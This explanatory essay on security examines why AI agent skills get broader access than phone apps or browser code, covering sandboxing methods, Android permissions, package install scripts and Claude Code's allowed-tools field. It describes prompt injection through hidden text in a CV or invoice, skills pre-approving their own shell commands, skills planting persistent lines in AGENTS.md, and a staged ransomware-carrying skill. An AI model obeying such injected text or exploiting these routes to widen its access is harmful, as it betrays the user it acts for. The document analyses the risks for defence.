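# Why AI agent skills are sandboxed less than conventional software

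## Agents, skills and the ways to confine a program

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses and carries out actions, such as reading files, running commands and calling online services. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to need it. A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, network addresses, processes and secrets that running code can reach. Phone apps and web pages normally run in sandboxes, but agent skills can often reach everything their user's account can.

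### One request through an agent

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the agent runtime, executes the actions described in that text and decides which ones to allow. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are runtimes for programming. OpenClaw, an open-source project that appeared in November 2025, is a more general runtime. People install it on their own machines and connect it to their files, mail and calendars.

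*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows a single request through an OpenClaw-style runtime. The user types "Document the weather forecast for next week in a spreadsheet." The runtime first assembles a system prompt, the standing text placed before the user's request. It contains the agent's identity, relevant memory (here the user's location), and descriptions of the available tools and installed skills. The runtime sends the system prompt and the request to the model as a message list. The model returns structured text naming a tool and its arguments, in this case a weather service and a place. The runtime parses that text, makes the call, appends the forecast to the message list, and sends the longer list to the model. The model then returns a call that writes the spreadsheet. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task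 as complete or when the runtime hits a step limit, and the user gets a reply.

The message list deserves the most attention. The user's request, the runtime's own rules and whatever came back from a website all sit in it as one run of text. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents of this kind and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted material in a shared context. An operating system, by contrast, gives each program its own memory. (They left coding agents out of the study, on the ground that those have more tightly controlled environments, so the finding does not automatically carry over to Claude Code or Codex.)

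They also compare the arrangement with an operating system. The model corresponds to a user whom an attacker may have tricked, the runtime to the operating system's core, tools to the requests that programs make to that core, and skills to programs. The comparison is most useful for showing how the two systems differ. An operating system enforces its rules from beneath the programs it controls. In many OpenClaw-style agents, the model, tools, memory and file access all operate at one level of trust, and some of the security rules are just sentences in the prompt, which later text can override.

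### What a skill contains

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published definition of the common format, requires only one file in a skill's directory, called SKILL.md. Authors can add scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. A small invented skill for PDF files could have this layout:

```text
pdf-processing/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── extract.py
└── references/
    └── forms.md
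```

Its SKILL.md could read:

```markdown
---
name: pdf-processing
description: Pulls text and tables out of PDF files and fills in
  PDF forms. Use when a task involves a PDF.
---

# Working with PDF files

1. Run `python scripts/extract.py INPUT.pdf`. It writes the text
   to `INPUT.txt`.
2. If the text file is empty, the PDF is a scan. Install a
   text-recognition program, run it, then repeat step 1.
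3. To fill in a form, read `references/forms.md` first.
4. Save results next to the original and leave the original alone.
```

The block between the dashed lines holds the metadata. The name and description are required. Optional fields include a licence, a compatibility note and allowed-tools, which lists tools the author marks as pre-approved. Agents load a skill in stages to save space in the model's context. At start-up, the runtime loads only the name and description of every installed skill, roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the user then asks for the totals from a PDF invoice, the model can pick this skill based on its description, and the runtime loads the full instructions, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. The script and the reference file stay on disk until the model needs them to follow the instructions.

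A tool is a program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that sends an email or runs a shell command. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research on skills, defines a skill almost as formally, as an executable module with a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for when to stop, and a callable interface with parameters and return values. The PDF skill meets only part of that definition. Its description works as the applicability condition and its numbered steps as the policy, but nothing in it marks the end of the job or lists parameters, and the format has no field for either.

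Pirch and colleagues take a looser view that fits such files better. In their view, a skill generally cannot be executed. It describes how to reach a goal, and the model picks the tool calls at run time, so one skill can lead to different calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. For example, step 2 of the PDF skill, "Install a text-recognition program", could turn into a package manager command, a download from a website, or a request for administrator rights. But the bundled script, extract.py, is ordinary code and does what its author wrote. Anyone trying to confine a skill has to deal with both the instructions and the code.

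### Granting access, and how it goes wrong

The standard vocabulary for limiting programs comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which set out eight design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Three of them come up often in arguments about agents.

Least privilege means that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. The PDF skill needs to read one invoice and write one text file, so it should not have access to the user's mail or to the SSH keys that open other machines. Least privilege mainly limits the damage that an error or an attack can do. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to check when someone misuses a permission, because fewer programs hold it.

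Fail-safe defaults means that a program starts with no access and the designer lists what it may use. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this approach because it makes the designer's mistakes easier to notice. If a sandbox opens only the invoices folder and the designer forgot that the script also needs a fonts folder, the script fails and somebody notices within the hour. If the sandbox instead opens everything except the SSH keys and the designer forgot to block the browser's saved passwords, the script runs normally and nobody notices that the passwords are exposed.

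Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Pirch and colleagues point out that on Unix-like systems almost any attempt to read stored data goes through a single system call, `read`, which makes that call a good place for a check. An agent can reach the same file through half a dozen command-line utilities or through a skill's own script. A check inside the operating system covers all of these routes, while a check attached to any one of them misses the rest.

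Saltzer and Schroeder also said that protection should be easy enough for people to apply routinely and correctly, which they called psychological acceptability. Agent products have had trouble meeting this requirement too.

Most everyday systems depart from least privilege through ambient authority, which is access that code has simply because of the account or session it runs in. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes it as authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and gives the Unix function open() as an example. A program calling open() names a file but presents no credentials, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program runs under. So extract.py can open the user's SSH keys the same way it opens an invoice, although nobody decided that a PDF script should have access to them.

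Ambient authority can lead to the confused deputy problem, in which someone leads a program to use its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. Hardy tells the original story, which he calls nearly true, in *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler (a program that translates source code) with permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which happened to be in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing records.

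The compiler's code had all been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to state which one a given write relied on. His remedy was to pass programs a capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises access to it, instead of just a file name.

An agent is in the compiler's position but is more vulnerable, because it receives data and instructions together as text, whereas the compiler received a file name as a file name. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions, so an attacker can steer an application remotely by planting text where the model is likely to retrieve it. The paper compared the effect to running arbitrary code. This attack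 is called prompt injection, and it works when an agent reads text from an untrusted source and follows it as if it were an instruction. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of a CV containing a line that tells the model to ignore its instructions and rate the applicant as the best fit. The applicant could hide the line from human readers by printing it in white on white. An invoice could contain such a line too. The PDF script would extract it along with the totals, and the runtime would append it all to the message list.

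### Where the boundary can lie

The kernel, the core of the operating system, directly controls memory, disks and network connections. Other programs reach these through system calls, which are requests to the kernel. All the common ways of confining a program put a barrier somewhere along that path. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts these methods by whether the barrier is in a kernel that the program shares with everything else on the machine, in a language runtime, or around a separate kernel.

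The lightest approach has the shared kernel apply rules to one process. On Linux, Landlock restricts which paths a process may read or write and which TCP ports it may use, and seccomp blocks whole types of system call. Neither requires administrator rights. Landlock can limit a process to the port for encrypted web traffic, but not to a single website. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) addresses this with a small supervisor process that checks each destination before a connection goes out. On macOS, the counterpart is Seatbelt, a policy that Apple's kernel enforces on a process.

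Containers, of which Docker's are the best known, also share the kernel but change what a program can see. The program gets its own process list, network and file tree, and anything the user has not placed inside is absent. Launchers such as bubblewrap do something similar without the packaged file system, or image, that a Docker container starts from.

gVisor puts a second kernel in between, one that runs as an ordinary program. The confined code makes its system calls to that kernel and has much less direct contact with the real one.

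A WebAssembly runtime confines the code that it executes. Code compiled to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, can reach files or the network only through functions that the runtime supplies. IronClaw, a security-focused relative of OpenClaw, runs only the tools that it calls directly in this way, and gives them access to one workspace folder and a list of approved web addresses. Pirch and colleagues note that tools from an MCP server, a separate program that offers tools over the Model Context Protocol, run outside the WebAssembly runtime.

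A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own minimal Linux kernel. Code inside it cannot call the host's kernel. To escape, the code would have to break through the virtual machine monitor, the software that runs the microVM. Amazon uses Firecracker microVMs to run customers' code on its Lambda service.

| Method | What code must defeat to reach the host | Start-up, per Wang and Zheng | Other costs |
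|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel rules on a process | The shared kernel | About 6 ms (Sandlock) | Rules differ by operating system; coarse network control without a supervisor |
| Container | The shared kernel | About 300 ms (Docker without root) | Images to build and maintain; account configuration |
| User-space kernel | gVisor's kernel, then the host's | About 200 ms | Slower system calls; trouble with some build tools |
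| WebAssembly runtime | The language runtime | Not measured | Ordinary programs and shell commands need porting or stay outside |
| MicroVM | The virtual machine monitor | About 100 ms (Firecracker) | Hardware virtualisation; guest images; file sharing with the host |

The start-up figures come from Sandlock's makers and favour Sandlock, so they are good only for orders of magnitude. Even so, the strongest boundary in the table is not the slowest to start. Wang and Zheng care about milliseconds because an agent can run dozens of short commands a minute. Starting thirty new containers at 300 ms each would add nine seconds of waiting to every minute of work. That delay mostly disappears if the whole agent runs inside one long-lived sandbox, as in NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper for such agents. But everything inside that sandbox shares the same permissions, so the PDF skill can reach whatever the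 mail skill can.

Prasakis ranks containers below microVMs in strength but declines to rank Seatbelt, because its relative strength depends on the type of attack. Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel has no exploitable flaws. All five methods are limited because they only control what code can reach, and a useful agent has to reach something. A microVM that holds a user's invoices and has an open internet connection protects the rest of the laptop very well, but it doesn't prevent code inside it from sending the invoices elsewhere.

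### Two claims

These tools are all ordinary and most are free, so it is odd that they are used so inconsistently around agent skills. One explanation is that skill marketplaces grew faster than the runtimes that load skills adopted sandboxing as a default. The other is that agents built with broad permissions are harder to keep to least privilege than conventional programs, because an agent works out what it needs while it is running.

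The two explanations call for different remedies. If timing is the only cause, vendors can fix the problem by changing a setting. If the claim about design is right, it is unclear what the setting should be, because nobody can list in advance the files and addresses that an instruction like "install a text-recognition program" will require. Both claims also assume that conventional software is better confined, which is true of a phone app but far less obvious for a package that a programmer installs from the command line.

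## How phones, browsers and servers came to confine software by default

Android comes closest to the confinement that critics say skills lack. It has run each app under a separate identity since the first Android phone went on sale in 2008. To see what that involves, suppose an ordinary phone app did the PDF skill's job of pulling totals out of invoices.

### From installation to a permission check

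When the user installs the app, Android gives it its own user ID, as the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains. Unix systems introduced these IDs to stop people who shared a computer from opening one another's private files, and Android uses them to separate apps in the same way. If the PDF app tries to open the mail app's database, the kernel blocks it. This works whatever language the app is written in, because the kernel enforces the rule. On Android, extract.py and the SSH keys would belong to different accounts instead of sharing one as they do on a laptop.

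An app that can open only its own files is not much use, so the developer ships a manifest, a file listing the other resources that the app wants. An invoice app that photographs paper bills and uploads the totals would include these lines:

```xml
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.CAMERA"/>
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.INTERNET"/>
```

*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) studied Android 2.2, which defined 134 permissions at three levels. Normal permissions covered things that might annoy the user, such as changing the wallpaper. Dangerous permissions covered private data and anything that cost money. In practice, only apps that came with the phone could get permissions at the highest level.

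Android checks a permission when an app uses a protected function. The app calls a library in its own process, and the library passes the request to a separate system process, which does the work only if the app holds the permission. The check has to happen in the system process because an app can bypass anything inside its own. Felt and colleagues found that the library sometimes ran the same check, but an app could skip it by contacting the system process directly. For a few permissions, including internet access, Android instead adds the app to a Linux group, and the kernel enforces the rule.

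This is close to complete mediation, but Felt and colleagues point out that Android 2.2 had no central place where every request had to pass a check. Google's programmers had to call the checking routine from each function that needed protection, and if they forgot, that function was left unprotected.

### Seven years to a run-time prompt

For its first seven years, Android asked users for permissions only once, when they installed an app. The installer listed every permission, and the user had to accept them all or not install the app. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) adds that users could not withdraw a permission afterwards. According to the Android Open Source Project, phone makers could also preinstall apps with permissions already granted, without telling anyone.

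Android 6.0 replaced this in 2015. An app had to request each dangerous permission while it was running, and the user could refuse it or take it back later. But the new rules applied only if the app targeted the new version and the phone ran it, as Lake (2015) told developers in *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions*. Old apps and old phones kept the earlier rules, and many old phones were still in use. Solanki and colleagues count at least seven versions of Android's programming interface in active use at any one time since 2014.

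Google kept tightening Android's restrictions on apps after that. Android 8.0 further restricted which system calls apps could make. Android 9 put each app that targeted it into its own SELinux sandbox (SELinux is a set of kernel rules that bind even administrator processes). From 2019, users could choose to share their location only while an app was open, and in 2020 Android began withdrawing permissions from apps they had stopped using.

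By contrast, Android loosened its control over network access. Solanki and colleagues report that Google moved the internet permission from the dangerous level to the normal one, so an app that lists it gets it without a prompt. A user who lets the invoice app read a folder has in effect let it send the folder's contents anywhere. Android does little to restrict outbound traffic, which matters if it is to be the standard for skills.

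### Browsers, Macs and cloud functions

Browsers took longer to confine code by default. Web pages have carried JavaScript since 1995, and the same-origin policy, which stops one site's scripts from reading another site's pages, is nearly as old. But the browser itself enforced that rule, so a flaw in the browser could expose the whole user account. Chrome, released in September 2008, ran page code in processes that the operating system kept away from the user's files. From 2010, Chrome's extensions listed their permissions in a manifest, while Firefox continued to load an older kind of add-on, with full access to the browser, until November 2017.

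Apple opened the Mac App Store in January 2011 and planned to require sandboxing that November. It postponed the deadline twice and began enforcing the rule for new submissions in June 2012. The rule still applies only to apps in the store, so a developer who finds the sandbox too restrictive can sell the same program from a website.

Confinement was easiest to introduce for cloud functions because Amazon could not offer to run strangers' code on its own machines without separating the customers. Its Lambda service gave each customer separate virtual machines from its launch in 2014. Firecracker microVMs, introduced in 2018, reduced the overhead enough to isolate individual functions in the same way.

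Platform owners isolated software early when they had no existing software to break, like Google in 2008, or when a breach would harm them directly, like Amazon. Where existing programs relied on wider access, the change took between a year and a half and thirteen years. It is therefore not unusual for a young format to lack a default sandbox, which somewhat weakens the criticism that skill marketplaces grew faster than their safeguards. This history also suggests that adding a default sandbox gets harder as people publish more skills.

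### How well Android's manifests fitted

A manifest limits an app to the permissions its developer requested, which may be more than the app needs. Felt and colleagues measured this with a tool called Stowaway. Google's documentation listed the required permissions for only 78 functions, so they modified Android 2.2 to log every permission check and ran automated tests that reached 85% of the programming interface. This produced a map of 1,259 functions that need a permission. Stowaway finds the calls an app's compiled code could make, uses the map to look up the permissions they need, and compares those with the manifest.

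Felt and colleagues took their sample from the Android Market in October 2010: the 100 most popular paid apps, the 764 most popular free ones and 100 recent free ones. They set 24 aside for testing, which left 940. They checked 40 of these by hand to see how often the Stowaway tool was wrong. Stowaway had reported 42 unnecessary permissions in those 40 apps, and 39 were in fact unnecessary. It flagged 323 of the other 900 apps (36%) as requesting more permissions than they used.

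Among the apps that Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% of those with unnecessary permissions had only one, and 94% had four or fewer. Many developers seem to have requested these permissions out of confusion. Of the apps that requested camera permission without needing it, 81% only opened the phone's own camera app, which has the permission itself. Other developers had copied a wrong answer from a message board or left in a permission from testing.

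The figure of about a third probably understates departures from least privilege, because Stowaway checks whether an app's code could use a permission, not whether the app has a good reason to. It would not flag a torch app that uploads the user's contacts. The study also dates from 2011 and leans towards popular apps, so it shows how a manifest system can go wrong rather than how apps behave now.

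Still, the errors were tolerable, as developers tended to request too many permissions rather than too few. Android denies access by default, so a developer soon notices a missing permission, while an unneeded one causes no trouble and remains in the released app. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) find that skills that declare any permissions more often declare too few than too many, which they attribute to the lack of enforcement.

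### The conditions behind it

**Behaviour fixed before release.** *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical app as built for a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can write a policy in advance and an outsider can check the policy against the code. Stowaway depended on this. It had trouble with reflection, a Java feature that lets a program pick which function to call while it is running. In 105 of the 900 apps, it could not determine what the reflective calls would do, and it flagged 53% of those apps, against 33% of the rest. Felt and colleagues suspected that both tool errors and real excess permissions contributed to the difference. Either way, the analysis worked less well when programs chose their actions at run time, which is most of what an agent does.

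Confining software by default requires a developer who can state what the program needs. The Android developers in the study mostly tried to do this, but a third still got it wrong, working from documentation that covered about one protected function in sixteen. Developers can meet this condition to varying degrees, and better tools would help, but somebody has to know what the program is for.

**Platform owners can refuse software.** After Google's Play Store began requiring six pages of justification from any app that wanted to read text messages, the number of apps with access to messages and call logs fell by 98% within a year, according to Solanki and colleagues. Those apps had all been through the permission system already, and the drop came when Google began to turn them away. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)*, first published in 2019, treats the platform as one of several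 parties, along with the user and the developer, whose consent every action needs. Android blocks the action if any of them withholds consent. Apple has similar control over the Mac App Store but not over programs that people download from websites.

Android checks permissions in the system process or the kernel, so an app cannot avoid the check. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, contrast this with MCP servers, each of which needs its own authorisation code. They examined 6,137 servers and judged 46% insecure, because those servers either did not check who was calling or reused an earlier approval for a different caller.

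Browsers confine web pages even though pages meet only some of these conditions. A page can load new scripts on every visit, and nobody declares in advance what those scripts will need, so browsers give every page the same narrow access. Lambda's microVMs work similarly, since Amazon can isolate a customer's function without knowing what it is for. Fixed behaviour and a competent developer therefore matter much less when all programs share the same limits than when each has its own permission list. Shared limits are practical only if useful programs can work within them. Most web pages can, because few need the user's files, and those that do can ask the user to pick a file.

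### Packages that run with the user's full access

Much conventional software is not sandboxed. A program downloaded and installed on Windows, macOS or Linux can usually open anything the user can, except a few folders and devices that some systems protect with a permission prompt. Some of the packages programmers use can also run code before anyone has started a program.

In January 2012 a developer, glyph (2012), opened a complaint titled *pip should not execute arbitrary code from the Internet* on the page of pip, the tool that installs packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI). It pointed out that pip fetched code and then executed it, and that many projects told their users to run pip as administrator. Pip has since improved how it verifies downloads, but the basic behaviour remains. PyPI offers packages in two forms. A wheel is ready-built, and pip only has to unpack it. A source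 distribution must be built first, and the build runs the author's code with the user's access. pip's own guide, *Secure installs*, says that installation by default involves running arbitrary code from packages, and it gives the option `--only-binary :all:` for installing only wheels. A security notice that Openwall (2026) carried on 29 July still described installing source distributions from an untrusted index as unsafe for this reason.

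Python's developers have discussed making wheels the default. *Preventing unwanted attempts to build sdists*, a thread on their forum, describes one proposal for pip to ignore source distributions whenever it finds a wheel. It also includes the objection that this would be hard to introduce without breaking some existing setups.

npm, the package manager for JavaScript, changed course this summer. Until then, installing one package let every package that it depended on run a script on the user's machine, including packages several steps removed that the user had never heard of. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) notes that very few packages need this, mostly those that compile some C or C++ code, and describes what an attacker did with it. The attacker published a harmless package called plain-crypto-js, waited eighteen hours and released a second version carrying malware. A compromised release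 of axios, a widely used library, then listed the package as a dependency. Anyone who installed that release got a remote-access program along with it.

Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, blocks these scripts by default. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the project must now approve any scripts that packages run before, during or after installation, as well as automatic builds of C and C++ code. npm also stops fetching dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses, which had offered another way to run code. A developer lists the blocked scripts with `npm approve-scripts --allow-scripts-pending`, approves the trusted ones and saves the choices in the project's package.json file. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirms that the new defaults are on. npm took sixteen years to make this change,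 according to blog.stephane-robert.info's *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code shipped by any*, and the rival tool pnpm had made it eighteen months earlier.

npm 12 controls whether an install script may start, but it doesn't sandbox the script. A script that the developer approves still runs with the developer's full access, and so does the package's main code once a program loads it. GitHub says it made the change because attackers had been using install scripts to steal credentials immediately instead of waiting for someone to run the package.

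### Where a skill fits

| Software | What runs on installation | What limits it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Android app | None of the app's code | Its own user ID, and permission checks outside the app |
| Web page | Nothing to install | The browser's sandbox and same-origin policy |
| npm package | Install scripts, only with approval since July 2026 | The user's account |
| PyPI package | The author's build code, if pip uses a source distribution | The user's account |
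| Skill | Nothing; the user copies a folder | Whatever limits the agent's session |

Installing a skill is safer than installing many packages in one narrow respect, because installation runs no code. Pandey and colleagues describe it as a copy, after which the skill works inside the agent's session with that session's files, network access and credentials. The danger starts when the agent loads the skill. A skill can also lead the agent to install packages, with the usual risks. If step 2 of the PDF skill leads the agent to run `pip install`, pip's defaults apply. If it leads to `npm install`, npm 12 blocks the install scripts until they are approved, but approval is an ordinary command that an agent with an unrestricted shell could run.

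Doug Seven argues in *Trust Without Verification* that skills are repeating the history of npm, PyPI and Docker with more at stake, because npm packages run "in the context of your project directory" while skills get all of the agent's access. The historical comparison is fair, but the contrast in access is wrong. Seven himself says that npm's install scripts ran with full permissions, so a malicious package on an unconfined laptop could read the same SSH keys as a malicious skill.

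Phone apps, web pages, Mac App Store programs and cloud functions all get some isolation without the user having to arrange it. Skills lag behind these, but are mostly typical when compared with packages and ordinary desktop programs. A better comparison is with an advertising library built into an Android app. Solanki and colleagues note that such a library runs with all of the app's permissions, so if the app can read contacts, the library can too. Android separates apps from one another but not the parts of a single app. A skill is to its agent roughly what that library is to its app, so applying Android's model to agents unchanged would isolate the agent as a whole but leave the skills inside it sharing all of its access.

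The fair standard depends partly on who is installing the software. A programmer who adds a package to a project can be expected to know that it will run as code, even if few programmers read it. Someone who connects OpenClaw to their mail and calendar and then picks a skill from a marketplace is in much the same position as a phone user in an app store, and phones have isolated apps by default since 2008.

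## What authority an installed skill receives

An installed skill normally gets whatever access its agent has, without requesting it. A phone would check the PDF skill's permissions at several points between installing it and running one of its scripts.

### From a copied folder to a running script

The user installs the skill by putting its folder where Claude Code looks for skills. According to Anthropic, a folder in the user's home directory makes the skill available in every project, while a folder in a project's repository makes it available to everyone who works on that project. A programmer can therefore install skills just by cloning a repository and starting Claude Code in it. When a user installs an Android app, Android gives the app its own user ID and reads the permissions in its manifest. Claude Code gives the skill no separate identity, and the skill format has no field for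 listing the files a skill will read or the addresses it will contact.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the runtime loads every skill's description at start-up, so the skill author's text reaches the model before the user has asked for anything, even if the skill never runs. An instruction hidden in the description could take effect through installation alone. Android has no equivalent step, because an app's store description plays no part in running the app. Claude Code strips control characters from the descriptions of skills it downloads from a user's claude.ai account, and it escapes angle brackets so that the text can't imitate the runtime's own formatting, but the wording still reaches the model.

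When the user asks for the total on an invoice and the model selects the PDF skill, the full instructions enter the conversation as a single message, which stays there across later turns. A phone user chooses which app to open. Here the model usually chooses, relying on the author's own description, and nothing checks that the instructions keep to what the description promised. (A skill's metadata can include a setting that lets only the user start it.)

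Li and colleagues hold that the instructions now carry operator-level authority, meaning that the model treats them like rules from whoever runs the service and does not let the user override them. Anthropic documents only that the instructions enter the conversation as a message, and Li and colleagues note that models differ in how they resolve conflicts between a skill and a user. The instructions' exact rank is therefore uncertain, but whatever it is, nothing in the context marks them as written by a stranger.

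The model follows step 1 of the instructions and requests `python scripts/extract.py invoice.pdf`. Claude Code compares this command with the session's permission rules, then runs it, asks the user, or refuses. This is the only real permission check, and it covers only the command. Once running, the script opens files and network connections under the user's account, and Claude Code does not monitor each access. On Android, the system process or the kernel would check each call the app made to a protected function.

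The model can't make up for the missing checks, because normally only the script's output enters its context, not the source. If extract.py also copied the user's SSH keys to a stranger's server, the model would receive the invoice text and continue the task.

Li and colleagues describe the gap in set notation. *A* is the set of all actions the agent can take, and *D* is the set of actions that a skill declares in its description and metadata. A skill can take any action in *A*, including the undeclared ones (*A* \ *D*), whereas a program whose declarations are binding can act only within *D*. For the PDF skill, *D* is roughly reading a PDF and writing a text file, while *A* on an unconfined laptop includes reading the SSH keys and opening any network connection.

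### What allowed-tools permits

The allowed-tools field is the closest thing the format has to a permission list, and its name is misleading. Suppose the author of the PDF skill adds this line to the metadata:

```yaml
allowed-tools: Read Bash(python:*)
```

In Claude Code, the line lets the model read files and run Python without an approval prompt until the user sends another message. Every other tool remains available under the session's ordinary rules, although a reader could easily take the line to mean that the skill can do only those two things. If the skill's instructions lead the model to run a download command, the user gets the usual prompt, or no prompt if the session's settings already allow the command. The instructions stay in the context after the grant ends.

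The entry for Python is also much broader than it looks, since a Python program can do nearly anything the user can. A careful author can instead name the exact command that runs the bundled script. That stops the model from running other Python code without a permission prompt, but the script can still do whatever its author wrote it to do.

Claude Code doesn't require the user to trust a project folder before it honours the field, so a skill in a freshly cloned repository can pre-approve its own tools, even in a non-interactive run. Anthropic warns that a skill can grant itself broad access this way and advises people to review the field before running Claude Code in a repository. A user's own deny and ask rules still override the field, and since version 2.1.282 an organisation can have Claude Code ignore it in project and personal skills.

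The allowed-tools field matters more when a skill contains injected commands. These are shell commands in SKILL.md that Claude Code runs while loading the skill, inserting their output before the model reads the text. They never trigger a permission prompt. In auto mode, Claude Code applies its own checks to actions that would otherwise need approval. Outside auto mode, the skill fails to load if no rule allows the command. Anthropic's documented workaround is to list the command in allowed-tools. An author can therefore write a command and approve it in the same file, and Claude Code will run it when a user or the model starts the skill.

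Claude Code lets a skill restrict itself through the `disallowed-tools` field, which removes the listed tools until the user's next message. Anthropic added this field to the common format's own set, and claude.ai rejects any uploaded skill that contains a field from outside the common format. An author who wants to publish one version everywhere can therefore pre-approve tools but has no field for removing them.

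Anthropic now documents the allowed-tools field as pre-approving tools in the Agent SDK, its library for building other agents on Claude Code. As in Claude Code itself, the field does not restrict other tools. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies the field and the SDK ignores it, which matches an older version of Anthropic's *Agent Skills in the SDK* but is no longer true.

The correction also affects their argument that differences between runtimes are dangerous because a user might rely on a restriction that one runtime enforces and another discards. The field only removes approval prompts, so a runtime that ignores it keeps those prompts and is therefore safer. The danger is instead that a user mistakes the list for a limit, which can happen under any runtime. Support for the field still varies, as the Agent Skills specification expressly allows. Dreadnode, for example, documents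 the field as guidance that the model sees but its runtime does not enforce.

SDK developers can also choose which skills the model may start. Anthropic's older page called this option "a context filter, not a sandbox", and the description still fits. The model doesn't see an excluded skill, but the skill's files remain on disk, where the agent can read them or run them through the shell.

### One approval, lasting access

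When people install a skill, they approve what they know about it from the description and whatever part of SKILL.md they have read. Li and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what people approve and the access the skill gets. The approval does not expire, covers every kind of action, and still applies if the skill's contents later change.

In a December 2025 demonstration, researchers at Cato CTRL, a security research group, built a skill that claimed to convert images to GIFs. Its bundled script downloaded and ran the MedusaLocker ransomware while returning harmless output to the agent. After a single approval, the skill could read and write files, download code and open connections without another prompt. The demonstration shows how much one approval can cover, but because researchers staged it, it doesn't measure how often users suffer such attacks.

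Li and colleagues somewhat overstate how freely skills act when they describe them as acting without confirmation of individual actions. In a Claude Code session that uses permission prompts, the model's own commands still go through the permission rules after a skill has loaded. The broad approval is usually the one for the script, since a single "yes" to `python scripts/extract.py` covers everything the script does. If the user saves that answer as a standing rule, it also covers future versions of the script.

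Installed skills can change without much notice. Claude Code monitors the skill folders and picks up an edited SKILL.md in the middle of a session. For skills from a user's claude.ai account, it checks for changes about every ten minutes while the session is in use. A changed skill doesn't need new approval, whereas an Android app that adds camera access in a new version needs the user's permission first.

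A skill's behaviour can change while its files stay the same. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 of the 2,871 marketplace skills that declared dependencies (99%) left at least one without a fixed version. The next time such a skill runs, it may fetch code that did not exist when the user approved the skill. Li and colleagues suggest tying each approval to a cryptographic hash of the skill's files, so that any edit would require a new approval. But repeated approvals could teach users to click without reading, and the hash would not cover packages that the skill downloads later.

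Removing a skill may not end its influence. Many agents read standing instructions from files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md when they start. A skill that can write to the project folder can add a line to one of these files, and the agent will keep following that line in sessions where the skill is inactive or removed.

### Plugins, MCP servers and skills

Before skills, developers had two ways to extend a language model, both with tighter declarations. OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, introduced in 2023, were remote services that the model called over the web. MCP servers followed in November 2024. The table is based on Li and colleagues' comparison but gives the facts behind their ratings instead of the ratings.

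| | ChatGPT plugin | MCP server | Skill | Who decides this for skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A manifest lists every operation, and the model can call no others | A typed list of tools, which leaves out the server's own file and network access | Only a name and description required; allowed-tools restricts nothing | The specification |
| Place of execution | The provider's server | A remote server or the user's machine | A managed environment on the Claude API; the user's machine in Claude Code | The runtime |
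| Isolation | No plugin code on the user's machine | None for a local server unless the client adds it | Anything from a sandbox to none | The runtime |
| Approval | For one conversation | At installation; later prompts depend on the client | At installation, and it survives updates | The specification, per Li and colleagues |
| Review before publication | Mandatory, by people and automated checks | None required | None required on the major community marketplaces | The marketplace |

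Plugins rank best in every row, but they were hard to write and could do less. An author had to describe the service in a machine-readable format and keep a server running, and a plugin could not express a long procedure with several steps. Few developers or users adopted them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Anyone who can write a page of instructions can publish a skill, and the skill can work on files that never leave the laptop. Allowing this required giving up some of the protection that plugins had.

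Li and colleagues also generously rate the boundary between instructions and data in plugins as secure, because a plugin's reply can't add to the operations the model may call. But the text of the reply still enters the model's context, so an injected instruction could make the model misuse operations it can already call. Running the plugin's code remotely protects the user's disk, but the provider receives whatever data the model sends.

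The specification fixes some properties of a skill and leaves others, including sandboxing, to the runtime. The same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox through the Claude API but with the user's full access in Claude Code, unless the user has turned on its isolation features. The statement that "skills run unsandboxed" can therefore only describe a particular runtime. In every runtime, the instructions are free text, no marker separates them from the data the agent reads, and the author need not declare what the skill will access.

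They put persistent approval in the same group, which seems wrong. As evidence, they cite Claude Code's documentation and the account of the ransomware demonstration. The specification defines a file format but no installation procedure, so a runtime could require new approval after every change and still conform to it. Claude Code already treats some skills differently depending on their source. In an ordinary session on the user's machine, it does not run injected commands from skills that it downloaded from claude.ai.

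Making up for the missing declaration is harder for a single runtime. It can sandbox the PDF skill, but the skill doesn't list what it needs, so the runtime can't use such a list to set the sandbox's limits. Li and colleagues observe that without this list, neither the user nor a checking tool can tell whether the limits are right.

### Proposals for permission fields

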